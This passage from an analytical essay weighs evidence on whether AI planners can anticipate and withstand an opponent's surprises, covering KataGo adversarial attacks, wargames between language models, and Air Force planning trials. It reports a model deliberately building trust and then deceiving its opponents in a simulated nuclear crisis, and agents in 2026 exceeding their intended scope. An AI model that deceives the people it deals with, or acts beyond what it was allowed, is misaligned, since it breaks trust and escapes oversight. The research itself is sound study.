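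An army will seldom have a copy of the enemy's planning software to practise against, but it might have something similar if both sides build their planners on the same public models. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could develop an exploit on an open system and then use it on a closed one.

### Three defences against new attackers

Wu responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, and lost all 50 games against one later version of KataGo. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 percent of 400 games against that version when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

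Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences more systematically:

- **Hand-made examples.** They tested later versions of KataGo, which had at least twice as much practice with ring positions.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** They trained KataGo against an attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and did this nine times. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself.
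- **A different kind of network.** KataGo's network is convolutional, which means that it builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that this might make large rings hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant points directly. It won two of three games against professionals.

They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The table shows how often the attackers won.

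| Defended program | New attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Long, thin ring | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Long, thin ring | 4,096 | 4% |
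| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

Attacks beat every defence, though the defences made it harder for an attack to succeed. The long, thin ring attack almost stopped working when the defender searched further. But even that attack took less than 5 percent of the computing that had gone into the program it beat, which Tseng and colleagues estimate was playing above human level.

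In the new "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, as if it could capture one back. Go's superko rule forbids the recapture because it would recreate an earlier position. Wu reports in a comment under *Beyond the Board*, an article about this research, that the network's predictions in these positions do not change when he changes the superko rule. The rule almost never matters, so the network seems to have learned to ignore it, even though KataGo has the rule in its program and an input that marks forbidden moves. This unstated planning assumption was exposed only by a hostile opponent.

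All the rings look like the same trick to a person, and Tseng and colleagues say that novices can easily learn to defend against it. But training on one kind of ring did not protect KataGo from another. Wu points out that rings can vary in size, the number and type of eyes, and whether the group inside is alive, among other things, so the combinations are practically endless. An attacker needs to find only one that works, and then has no reason to look for others.

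A defender would like to find every weakness, but in the nine rounds, looking for attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Methods that find weaknesses with less computing would therefore help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis, describes one such method, MADRID, which looks for situations that expose a program's mistakes without training a new attacker.

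Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, often called a league. The evidence so far is mixed. In tests reported in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), league training and similar methods generally made programs harder to exploit than training alone did, but a newly trained attacker still learned to beat every one of them more than half the time. *GARIP* (2026) found that its method of stabilising self-play helped in games where ordinary self-play tends to cycle, with each new strategy beating the last but losing to an older one. In a game without such cycles, ordinary self-play was the hardest to exploit. Nobody knows in advance which sort of game a war will resemble, though commanders have revived old methods when their opponents stopped preparing for them.

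Researchers have also tried changing the network's design. In 2025, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, by Ju, Wu and colleagues, combined convolutional and transformer parts. On 24 games from the original attack, this cut the attack's estimated probability of success from 70 percent to 24 percent. The improvement is large, but it was measured on a fixed set of old games, and earlier defences had also done well against known attacks. David Wu says in the interview that KataGo now judges the vast majority of known ring positions correctly. He still considers the basic problem unsolved, because nobody can make a network reliable in all ring positions.

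### How a champion beat KataGo in 2026

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one, apparently without using a ring attack. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he began each game with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, and that many experts would have counted even one win as a success. The time rules also favoured him. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, reports that Shin had five hours per game plus extra time for late moves, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate while he was thinking.

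International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that in the game Shin lost, he struggled to answer an unfamiliar move by the machine near the start and later lost the rest of his lead by miscalculating.

For the second game he chose an opening that made surprises less likely. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that he followed a known sequence of more than 50 moves without a mistake, which settled a quarter of the board. Later he took a calculated risk and cut KataGo's central group in two. In the third game he concentrated on territory and avoided fights.

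Shin's wins seem to have owed more to preparation and to simplifying the game while he was ahead than to the human ability to play bold or unexpected moves, which he praised afterwards. A commander with a secure advantage might similarly close off routes and options until the enemy has few ways left to do anything unexpected. However, three games are very little evidence, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently, even with the handicap.

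### StarCraft, Dota and a simulated dogfight

People still cite several older contests in arguments about machine planning. The systems involved are now outdated, and each contest tested something slightly different.

StarCraft II is a video game in which players build armies and see only the parts of the map near their own forces. In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat the professional player Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, by five games to nil. MaNa won a live exhibition game the following month, but the results aren't directly comparable because he faced a newer version that had to move its view around the map as a person does. He kept flying a small force to the edge of AlphaStar's base, and each time AlphaStar turned its main army back to respond, which gave him time to build a stronger army. A human player would probably have left a few units to defend the base after the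 second time. Later in 2019, DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league that included opponents designed to find its weaknesses, and it reached Grandmaster, the game's highest rank.

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game between teams of five. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, and OpenAI then let the public play against it for a few days. It lost 42 of 7,257 games, or about 0.6 percent. A record that is superb in a tournament might not be good enough in a war, because an enemy who found a way to win would use it again, and OpenAI Five did not learn between games.

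In DARPA's AlphaDogfight trials of August 2020, a program by Heron Systems won all five simulated dogfights against an experienced F-16 pilot. The simulator gave the program the exact position of the pilot's aircraft, which real sensors often can't do. DARPA has since moved to real aircraft, and in September 2023 a modified F-16 under AI control, with safety pilots on board, flew practice dogfights against one flown by a human pilot. DARPA did not publish the score. The flights were a serious test of whether such software can fly safely, but they provide little evidence of how it would handle a tactic its developers had not considered.

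### What if the rules change during play?

In all of these games the rules stayed the same, and only the opponent's play was new. From 2019, a DARPA programme called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) tested what happens when the rules change too. Evaluators had an agent play a series of games, such as Monopoly or a version of Angry Birds, and at some point changed the game without warning.

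They measured detection and adaptation separately. An agent counted as detecting the change only if it raised its first alarm afterwards, so it could not score well by raising alarms constantly. To measure adaptation, they compared the agent's results after the change with those of a standard agent under the old rules. To use invented numbers, if the standard agent won 80 percent of games before the change and the tested agent won 60 percent after it, the tested agent kept three-quarters of normal performance, whether or not it reported the change.

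It is useful to separate the two abilities because either can exist without the other. The fire officer who ordered his crew out of the burning house had detected a change without understanding it. A program with flexible tactics may cope with a change without detecting it, but then it won't warn its staff when it meets a change it can't cope with.

SAIL-ON's evaluators chose changes to cover many kinds of novelty, whereas an enemy chooses the change that does the most damage. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) measured how much this matters by having an adversary remove some of an agent's options during play, mostly in simplified versions of poker. The adversary did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal in a game with 50 possible states, and 4.8 times as much in a related game with 5,531 states. More training did not help the agents recover. The worst losses came from removing options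 at the decisions that mattered most, and the number of options left was a poor guide to an agent's performance.

These experiments suggest that testing a planner against randomly chosen surprises will make it look safer than it is, and that this overestimate may grow as the simulation becomes more realistic.

### Unfamiliar games with no enemy

Newer systems have done far better at learning unfamiliar rules. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of games without instructions, so an agent has to explore each game, infer its rules and goal, and plan accordingly (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50 percent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent.

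Astra's score of 62.7 percent comes from the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, this harness carries forward only the notes that a model selects. Astra scored 99.9 percent with an alternative harness that also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long exchanges. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing that score with the 7.8 percent of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 percent.

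With the alternative harness, Astra scored 96.7 percent even when testers set its reasoning effort to none, far more than it scored on the standard harness at full effort. OpenAI had found something similar in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first. A machine planner that copes badly with a new situation may be losing what it has already worked out about that situation, which engineers can fix more easily than an inability to learn.

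ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a learned system can only extend patterns from its training data. If abduction means producing good explanations for puzzling observations, Astra did it more efficiently than most people.

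But these games have no opponent. Their rules don't change in response to what the agent learns, and nobody plants false clues or hides a rule until it would do the most harm. The agent can try something, see its real effect and try again. KataGo's attacker, by contrast, kept searching until it found the positions that KataGo misjudged most badly.

Astra's score is therefore better evidence about recovering from a surprise than about anticipating one. The Israeli army made a similar recovery in October 1973, when it worked out within days how the new Egyptian missiles changed the battle. A system that can infer new rules in a few dozen actions might shorten that process considerably, provided it gets clear reports and the force survives long enough to supply them.

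### Producing surprise and withstanding it

Machines have also produced moves that people had ruled out. The best-known is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts first took for a mistake. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000, and went on to win the game. Two games later, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had rated about equally unlikely. AlphaGo continued to overestimate its position for several moves and lost the game.

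Wu found smaller examples when he used KataGo to analyse Go on a seven-by-seven board, which people had been trying to solve since at least the 1990s. KataGo confirmed many of their conclusions, but several moves into one sequence it found a surprising move that gains Black a point, which their careful analysis had missed for decades.

The Heron program's surprising move in the AlphaDogfight trials was to fly straight at its opponent and fire as the two aircraft closed. Pilots know about this attack, but safety rules forbid it in training because the aircraft could collide. The program had no such rule and no life to lose. An analyst who listed only moves that human pilots would accept could easily leave this attack out. As more forces use uncrewed aircraft, opponent models based on human caution will probably become less reliable.

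Outside games, AI agents tested in 2026 also acted in ways their testers had not foreseen. After one such incident, OpenAI designed a new evaluation of whether a model will exceed its intended scope, and describes it in *GPT-6 Astra*.

None of this shows that a machine can withstand surprise. KataGo can find moves that astonish professionals, but it lost to a trick that a novice can learn to stop. The program that found the trick could not beat an ordinary amateur. As with Van Riper, success in attack is weak evidence of skill in defence, and a program can improve its chances in attack by trying millions of ideas in private and keeping the best. Hill and Blair base their case for machine strategy mostly on machines' ability to surprise an opponent, which gives a commander little reason to trust a machine to withstand surprise.

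KataGo's attackers needed complete access to their target. An enemy usually lacks that access to a staff's plan, but the staff itself has it, and could train or instruct a program solely to defeat the plan and run it overnight. The program might be useless for anything else, and it would find only the attacks that its simulation allows. It could still help, because the ring went unnoticed for years even though every player could see the whole board, and a staff has far less time to look for a similar weakness in its own plan.

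## Can language models predict a thinking opponent?

The program that beat KataGo could use a copy of KataGo's network to predict its replies, but a military staff has to forecast an enemy commander's moves from what the enemy has said and done. *AI Arms and Influence*, by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, tests how well language models make such forecasts in simulated nuclear crises. Payne was one of the optimists whom Hunter and Bowen set out to refute, but several of his results reflect poorly on the models.

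### How the crisis game worked

Payne used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had better nuclear forces, and the other had a larger army.

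On every turn, each model went through four steps:

1. **Reflection.** It assessed the situation, its own abilities and how far it could trust the opponent.
2. **Forecast.** It named the action it expected from the opponent and said whether its confidence was high, medium or low.
3. **Signal.** It announced what it intended to do.
4. **Action.** It chose what to do, which could differ from the signal, and explained the choice in the light of its forecast.

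Both models finished all four steps before either saw the other's signal or action. Unlike a Go player, neither could wait and react, so each had to rely on its forecast.

The players chose from 30 actions, each with a number they could not see. Complete surrender was −95, a return to the starting positions 0, all-out conventional war 100, a first tactical nuclear strike 450 and all-out nuclear war 1,000. The side that chose the higher action generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. Nine games were open-ended and could run for up to 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, which both sides knew, and the side with more territory at the deadline won.

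### How accurate were the forecasts?

The table shows how the forecasts compared with what opponents did, in points on the escalation scale.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Average of actual action minus forecast | −6 | +43 | −55 |
| Forecasts within 50 points | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |

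GPT-5.2's forecasts tended to underestimate aggression, while Gemini's tended to overestimate it. Payne presents the average errors as results from the open-ended games, but his appendix gives the same three figures for the whole tournament and no separate ones for games with deadlines. We therefore can't tell from the averages whether the forecasts got worse as a deadline approached.

They are also hard to interpret because the steps on the scale are uneven. Border incursions are 50 and all-out conventional war is 100, so a model that forecast an incursion and faced all-out war was still within 50 points. Higher up, a single step can be worth 150. About 80 of GPT-5.2's roughly 280 forecasts came from the game it played against itself, in which neither side went above 125 in 40 turns, and this probably made its average look better. Payne also doesn't compare the models with a simple rule,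 such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last action.

In the open-ended games, Claude was both the best forecaster and the most successful player. It won all six of its games against the other models, while GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games. In the games with deadlines, GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games, including all three against Claude.

### The forecasts that lost games

GPT-5.2 won several of those games with a sudden escalation near the end. The table shows four such moves and what the opponent wrote and predicted just before each one.

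| Scenario and turn | What the opponent had noted | Forecast | GPT-5.2's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standoff, turn 11 of 12 | Claude: desperation might override GPT-5.2's restraint | Nuclear test as a demonstration (250) | Nuclear threat against major cities (850) |
| First strike, turn 5 of 15 | Gemini: false alarms might hide a real strike | Nuclear threat against military forces (350) | Final warning before a strategic strike (950) |
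| Regime survival, turn 19 of 20 | Gemini: GPT-5.2 does less than it threatens | All-out conventional war (100) | Several tactical nuclear strikes (725) |
| Resource race, turn 15 of 15 | Claude: GPT-5.2 has done what it announced for five turns | Full-scale conventional assault (80) | One tactical nuclear strike (450) |

In the standoff, Claude led by 3.98 points and needed only about one more to win. It had noticed that GPT-5.2 made nuclear threats without carrying them out, and took this as a sign that something was holding GPT-5.2 back. Claude also wrote that desperation might change this, but it still predicted a demonstration and lost.

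Gemini made a similar mistake in the first-strike game. It wrote that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might mask a real attack, but predicted another threat instead. In the regime-survival game, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional assault, and Gemini then called the next threat a bluff too.

Payne describes these as cases in which a model identified the danger and still forecast restraint. "Restraint" understates forecasts of a nuclear test or an all-out conventional war, but the forecasts were too low. The first three were 600, 600 and 625 points below what GPT-5.2 chose, many times the models' average errors.

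These failures don't fit the abduction argument very well. If machines cannot form new hypotheses, the models should never have considered that an opponent might strike. In the first two games, Claude and Gemini did consider a drastic escalation by the opponent but gave it too little weight. Israel's intelligence analysts made the same kind of mistake in 1973.

Gemini's forecast may also have been reasonable, because each model had to name one action and couldn't report how likely it thought the others were. Suppose Gemini had thought all-out conventional war 60 percent likely and a nuclear strike 40 percent likely. Conventional war would then have been the correct forecast, and we would have to judge Gemini by whether its own action guarded against a nuclear strike. Payne asked only for a rough level of confidence, so we can't tell from his data whether a model estimated the danger poorly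 or made a reasonable estimate that turned out badly.

### What the accident rule changed

In two of those games, an accident turned GPT-5.2's move into all-out nuclear war, which only Gemini ever chose deliberately. Payne had added random accidents to imitate the confusion of a crisis. Any action at the nuclear level, from 125 upwards, had a 5 to 15 percent chance of moving one to three steps up the scale. In the regime-survival game, an accident raised GPT-5.2's move three steps, from 725 to 1,000, and in the first-strike game another raised its move one step, from 950 to 1,000.

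*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post about the experiment, objects that the accidents could only make things worse. It argues that random noise in both directions would have represented accidents more fairly. It also criticizes Payne for mixing accidents with choices in his totals, and for writing at one point as if GPT-5.2 had been willing to fight an all-out war. Payne says clearly elsewhere that accidents caused both cases.

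The objection is a good reason to distrust headlines about bloodthirsty machines. It matters less for the forecasts, because they were about 600 points too low even compared with what GPT-5.2 chose. But if Payne used the final actions to calculate the average errors, accidents will have inflated those errors somewhat, because no forecaster could have known when an accident would happen.

A good forecaster could still have allowed for these accidents. At 10 percent a turn, an opponent that stays at the nuclear level for ten turns has about a 65 percent chance of at least one. Accidents happened on 46 turns in the tournament, and the software notified each model of its own. Yet the models tended to treat an opponent's accident as deliberate, and they never told an opponent that their own escalation had been unintended, although the prompts invited them to consider it.

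### Reading a deceptive opponent

Claude's signals followed a pattern that its opponents could have learned. When it acted at a low level, its action matched its announcement 84 percent of the time. When it acted between 200 and 500 points, it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time, and above 500 points it did so 60 percent of the time. Payne thinks, based on what Claude wrote in private, that it deliberately built trust when the stakes were low and exploited that trust when they were high.

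When Claude repeatedly went further than it had signalled, GPT-5.2 attributed this to incompetence. It wrote that Claude showed "poor self-calibration" and either misjudged how others would see its moves or could not control its own escalation. Payne calls this projection, meaning that GPT-5.2 valued consistency and assumed Claude was trying and failing to be consistent.

GPT-5.2's interpretation had some basis. The accident rule did take control away from players, always in the same direction as the pattern GPT-5.2 had identified. But accidents affected at most about one nuclear-level action in seven, far too few to explain Claude's record. A commander who mistakes deception for incompetence will expect more blunders and will probably be slow to look for a purpose behind them.

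Payne finds the models' descriptions of one another remarkably perceptive, but some of them relied heavily on information the software provided. On every turn, the software listed the opponent's last five signals and actions and marked which ones matched, so spotting a bluffer required little inference. On the third turn of one game, GPT-5.2 called Gemini's leader erratic, dramatic and dangerously tolerant of risk, but the intelligence briefing had already described the leader in nearly those words.

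### How far do these results reach?

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and he expected newer models to supersede the three he tested. They soon did. GPT-5.2's successors include GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The effect of deadlines is hard to isolate because each deadline was part of a particular scenario. In the first-strike scenario, for example, both players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, which is close to an instruction to escalate.

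No move in the tournament was unanticipated in the strict sense. GPT-5.2's strikes were on the list of options that every player had, just as the riverbed was on the Boer officer's list. The options also included eight ways of backing down, from a symbolic concession to complete surrender, and no model used any of them.

The players were all language models, which limits what the games can show about people. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that a wargame exists to study human judgement, so a game between language models provides data only on those models. They also suggest that the models escalated so readily because of their training data. The published literature on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. The private discussions in which officials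 express doubts seldom reach the training data.

If they are right, the problem affects a model's forecasts as well as its choices. A model that learned about governments from their public threats may expect a real government to be bolder than it is. Payne's games couldn't reveal this error, because the opponents had learned from similar texts.

Panda and Reddie would still let language models help human players think through an adversary's likely responses. They say none of their recommended uses requires a model to simulate human strategic judgement, but this one seems to require something close to it, since a list of likely responses is only as good as the model of the opponent used to produce it.

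### Models beside human experts

In an earlier experiment that did include people, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave the same fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The people and the models played separately. Each human team advised the American president at two points in the crisis, choosing from 21 possible actions. In the models' games, a single model did the same by writing the discussion of an imaginary team of six.

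GPT-3.5 chose actions about as often as the experts did on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. By this count, the more capable models resembled the experts less. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let an AI weapon select targets. Adding the president's instructions to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, even though those instructions included avoiding escalation.

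Lamparth and colleagues told some teams in this study that China wanted to escalate and others that it wanted to preserve the status quo. This changed the choices of all three models, as it did those of the experts. The result contradicts Payne, who cites the study as evidence that models could not take account of differences between opponents. But the models' choices did not differ significantly with the characters of the players on their own team, even when the researchers described every player as a pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath. The researchers also say the simulated discussions had a "farcical harmony".

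This is a different weakness, but it still matters for predicting an enemy, because a staff might ask a language model to play a cautious enemy general and then a reckless one, and see much the same behaviour from both. Payne's newer models may share the weakness to some degree. They played two leaders, a cautious intellectual and an unpredictable risk-taker, and he reports that each model kept its own distinctive style whichever leader it played.

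The experiment did not test forecasting. The researchers told the players how China was behaving, and a team's choices at the first decision point did not affect what it faced at the second. The models are also long out of date.

AI players are not always more aggressive than human ones. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* describes another simulated Taiwan crisis, in which the human players kept escalating while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. The result probably depends on which model is playing and how the organisers word the instructions.

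*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) had eight newer models act out a dispute over Greenland and compared their actions with those of governments in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) measures models' tendencies in decisions about escalation, proliferation and arms control. Both papers study what a model would do itself, which is a poor guide to how well it predicts what someone else will do. GPT-5.2's own tendency towards restraint, for example, seems to have led it to predict restraint from others.

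### When is a withdrawal an invitation?

The claim that machines misread people still often relies on an older wargame, which RAND ran for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. RAND found that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. It also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, particularly attempts to calm a crisis.

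Hughes (2020) reports in *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* that when a human player pulled forces back to calm the situation, the machines were likely to treat the withdrawal as a tactical advantage and pursue it. When a human player moved forces forward to show determination, they tended to treat the move as an imminent threat and attack. Hughes, a U.S. Air Force pilot, attributes this to AI only detecting statistical patterns, whereas people ask why another mind would have acted in a certain way.

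The game took place before language models could play such a role, so its machines probably behaved as people in 2020 programmed or expected them to. Hughes's explanation is harder to apply to current systems, because Payne's models wrote at length about what their opponents believed and wanted, and what their opponents thought of them. This might be pattern matching, but it addresses the question that Hughes thought machines would not address.

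A withdrawal is sometimes a real opportunity. In the open-ended games, Claude treated GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness, pressed forward and won every time. Payne's rules encouraged this by giving territory to whichever side escalated further. In a real crisis, treating restraint as weakness could start a war that both sides were trying to avoid. A withdrawal looks the same whether the enemy is tired, conciliatory or preparing an ambush, so a planner needs other evidence about what the enemy wants.

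### Playing against an enemy that keeps moving

Payne's players exchanged a few large decisions. In combat, a planner also has to direct many units while the enemy moves its own. *RTSGAMEBENCH* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) tests models on this in Beyond All Reason, a video game in which players build armies, scout and fight on very large maps. The models received text and pictures of the map. They played full games in pairs, in teams and in four-sided contests, usually seeing only what their own side could see.

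Kim and colleagues found that leading models struggled where people succeeded, especially when they had to coordinate with allies or deal with several opponents at once. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than most human testers. Having other players in the game may explain part of the difference, but the two tests also used different models and very different games.

The researchers also designed short games that each emphasise one skill. In one, the player has to protect a commander against waves of attackers and knows in advance which units each wave will contain. A model can do well by preparing carefully, without forecasting anything. Another game comes closer to testing whether a model can understand an enemy. The player has to destroy a building inside a fortified base, can discover the defences only by scouting, and then has to choose forces to suit them.

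None of these opponents thought about the model the way Claude thought about GPT-5.2. In the full games, the other players were the game's built-in programs, set to fixed difficulty levels. The game also paused while the model worked out its next orders, which removed the time pressure a headquarters would face.

Between those pauses, the model's units followed conditional orders, such as moving to one place and then another. Kim and colleagues listed in advance the events that would interrupt these orders and prompt a new plan. Any other change had to wait until the next scheduled pause. A military staff also sets its decision points in advance, so it can be similarly slow to respond to events it didn't anticipate.

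### Forecasting a break in the pattern

A model can be very accurate on average and still fail on the one turn that decides a game. If an opponent chooses nuclear signalling (125) for 18 turns and issues a final nuclear warning (950) on the 19th, a forecaster who predicts 125 every time is exactly right 18 times and wrong by 825 points once. That forecaster may well lose the game despite an average error of about 43 points, roughly half of Claude's.

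An accurate description of the opponent's past doesn't prevent this. Suppose an opponent has made five threats and carried out none. A standard rule for estimating a probability from a short record adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which puts the chance that the sixth threat is real at one in seven, or about 14 percent. The rule assumes that the sixth threat comes in circumstances like those of the first five, which is probably false if the opponent is about to lose and makes the threat one turn before a deadline.

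Claude and Gemini had enough information to question it. They knew the deadline and the score, and could have considered what they would do themselves if they were losing with almost no turns left. GPT-5.2 reasoned this way in the resource race, writing in its notes that there was "no future turn to recover". Payne's results show that GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, but its opponents had only the record of the game they were playing.

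No human players took part, so nobody knows whether they would have predicted the strikes. A fairer test would give people and models the same roles, ask both for the probability of every possible action, and score separately the turns on which the opponent's behaviour changed sharply. To include unanticipated moves, the test would also have to let players describe their own actions and have an umpire decide the results.

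Until somebody runs such a test, a staff could address part of the problem by asking the model a second question. A model asked for the enemy's most likely next move will tend to predict more of what the enemy has already done. The staff could also ask what would make this enemy abandon that pattern, then check whether any of those conditions already holds. In the standoff, Claude had named one such condition, desperation, and its opponent was losing and one turn from the deadline.

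## What have trials of AI planning tools with military staffs tested?

In 2025 the U.S. Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which planning software and military personnel worked on the same problems. Unlike Payne's games, which pitted language models only against one another, these experiments allowed the Air Force to compare the software with the people whose work it might take over.

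### Ten plans in eight seconds

DASH-2 dealt only with choosing the best available weapon system to destroy a target that the crew had already identified. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to develop tools for this task.

Staff using their usual methods produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the difference in speed at 400-fold. But Major General Robert Claude, who gave the figures, said that not all the machine plans were workable. Their errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather, and he expected people to keep checking the plans for the foreseeable future.

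Henley's official account is more favorable and describes the software's accuracy as on par with human performance. Both accounts could be right, since the human plans may also have contained errors. Henley also says that in one case 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, and that a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 30 percent were invalid, a staff would have 90 bad plans among the 300 for each problem. Checking all 300 at one minute each would take five hours, far longer than writing three plans by hand. A sensible staff would check only the few that the software ranked highest, but then the quality of their options would depend heavily on how well the software ranked the plans.

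The extra plans also covered only what Blue, the friendly side, could do, so they didn't add to the staff's list of possible enemy actions. Three hundred ways to attack a known target may still be useful.

### What did the 97 percent measure?

In the DASH-3 experiment in September 2025, personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain faced harder problems. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, some were standard tasks, such as planning an airstrike or redirecting aircraft whose base had been damaged. Others were more obscure, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

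Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and that evaluators considered 48 percent of these plans viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the figure for the best tool was 97 percent.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, gave Breaking Defense reasons for caution about the results. The organisers deliberately took participants outside their normal training and put them under pressure, giving them an hour to solve problems that spanned air, sea, space and cyberspace. Most knew only air operations, and one had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to use unclassified stand-ins for the networks they knew. Experienced joint planners would probably have scored higher than 48 percent.

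People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including the commander's intent and spreadsheets of missile and jammer data. People often forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure, whereas "the computer does not forget," Ohlund said. This seems a fair advantage for the software, because real staffs also forget things under stress.

A more serious problem is that the company behind the 97 percent tool had first put the figures into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages so that its software could use them. People did this work, and the time of less than a minute apparently doesn't include it. A headquarters might prepare data on its own aircraft and missiles years in advance, but it couldn't do that for something the enemy had just done for the first time.

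The comparison is also between the best of several tools and people in general. Neither account gives scores for the other tools or the best human team, or the number of plans the evaluators judged. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. The Air Force counts generating courses of action as one of 13 steps in producing a plan that units can carry out.

Even with these reservations, DASH-3 is some evidence against the common view that people generally handle unfamiliar problems better than machines. The participants did badly on problems they had not practised, much like the fire chiefs at the burning oil tank. Breaking Defense concludes that people do best with familiar things in familiar surroundings.

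A problem can be unfamiliar because a person has never practised it or because the planner's model leaves something out. The drifting warship in DASH-3 was new to most participants, but the briefing contained data for dealing with it. The Boer officer in the raid on the horses knew his ground and his enemy well but had left out the move that mattered. DASH-3 suggests that software can beat inexperienced people when someone has already collected and organised the relevant facts. It doesn't show what either would do when a relevant fact is missing.

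### Did an enemy respond to the plans?

Neither account of DASH-3 mentions anyone who played the enemy and reacted to the plans. The viability score does not seem to require such a player, since War on the Rocks describes it as essentially whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the available forces. The briefing did include the probability that each weapon would defeat a given target, but those probabilities do not account for an enemy who moves his air defences after seeing where the bombers go.

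The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers added some disruptions by hand, announcing events such as closed airfields and delays. This method is called white carding. Henley doesn't report how well the human and machine plans worked under these disruptions.

The Air Force has continued these trials. EIN Presswire's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* describes MASH, a two-week experiment that combined software from the first three DASH events and included Space Force personnel. In *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026), Ohlund says that analysis of the May trial was still under way but that early trends showed much faster decisions. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports on a later two-week event in which researchers collected data on participants' workload and tested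 a way of buying software quickly. The results are useful to an air force but have little to do with anticipating an opponent's unexpected moves.

### A flawed plan at the Army War College

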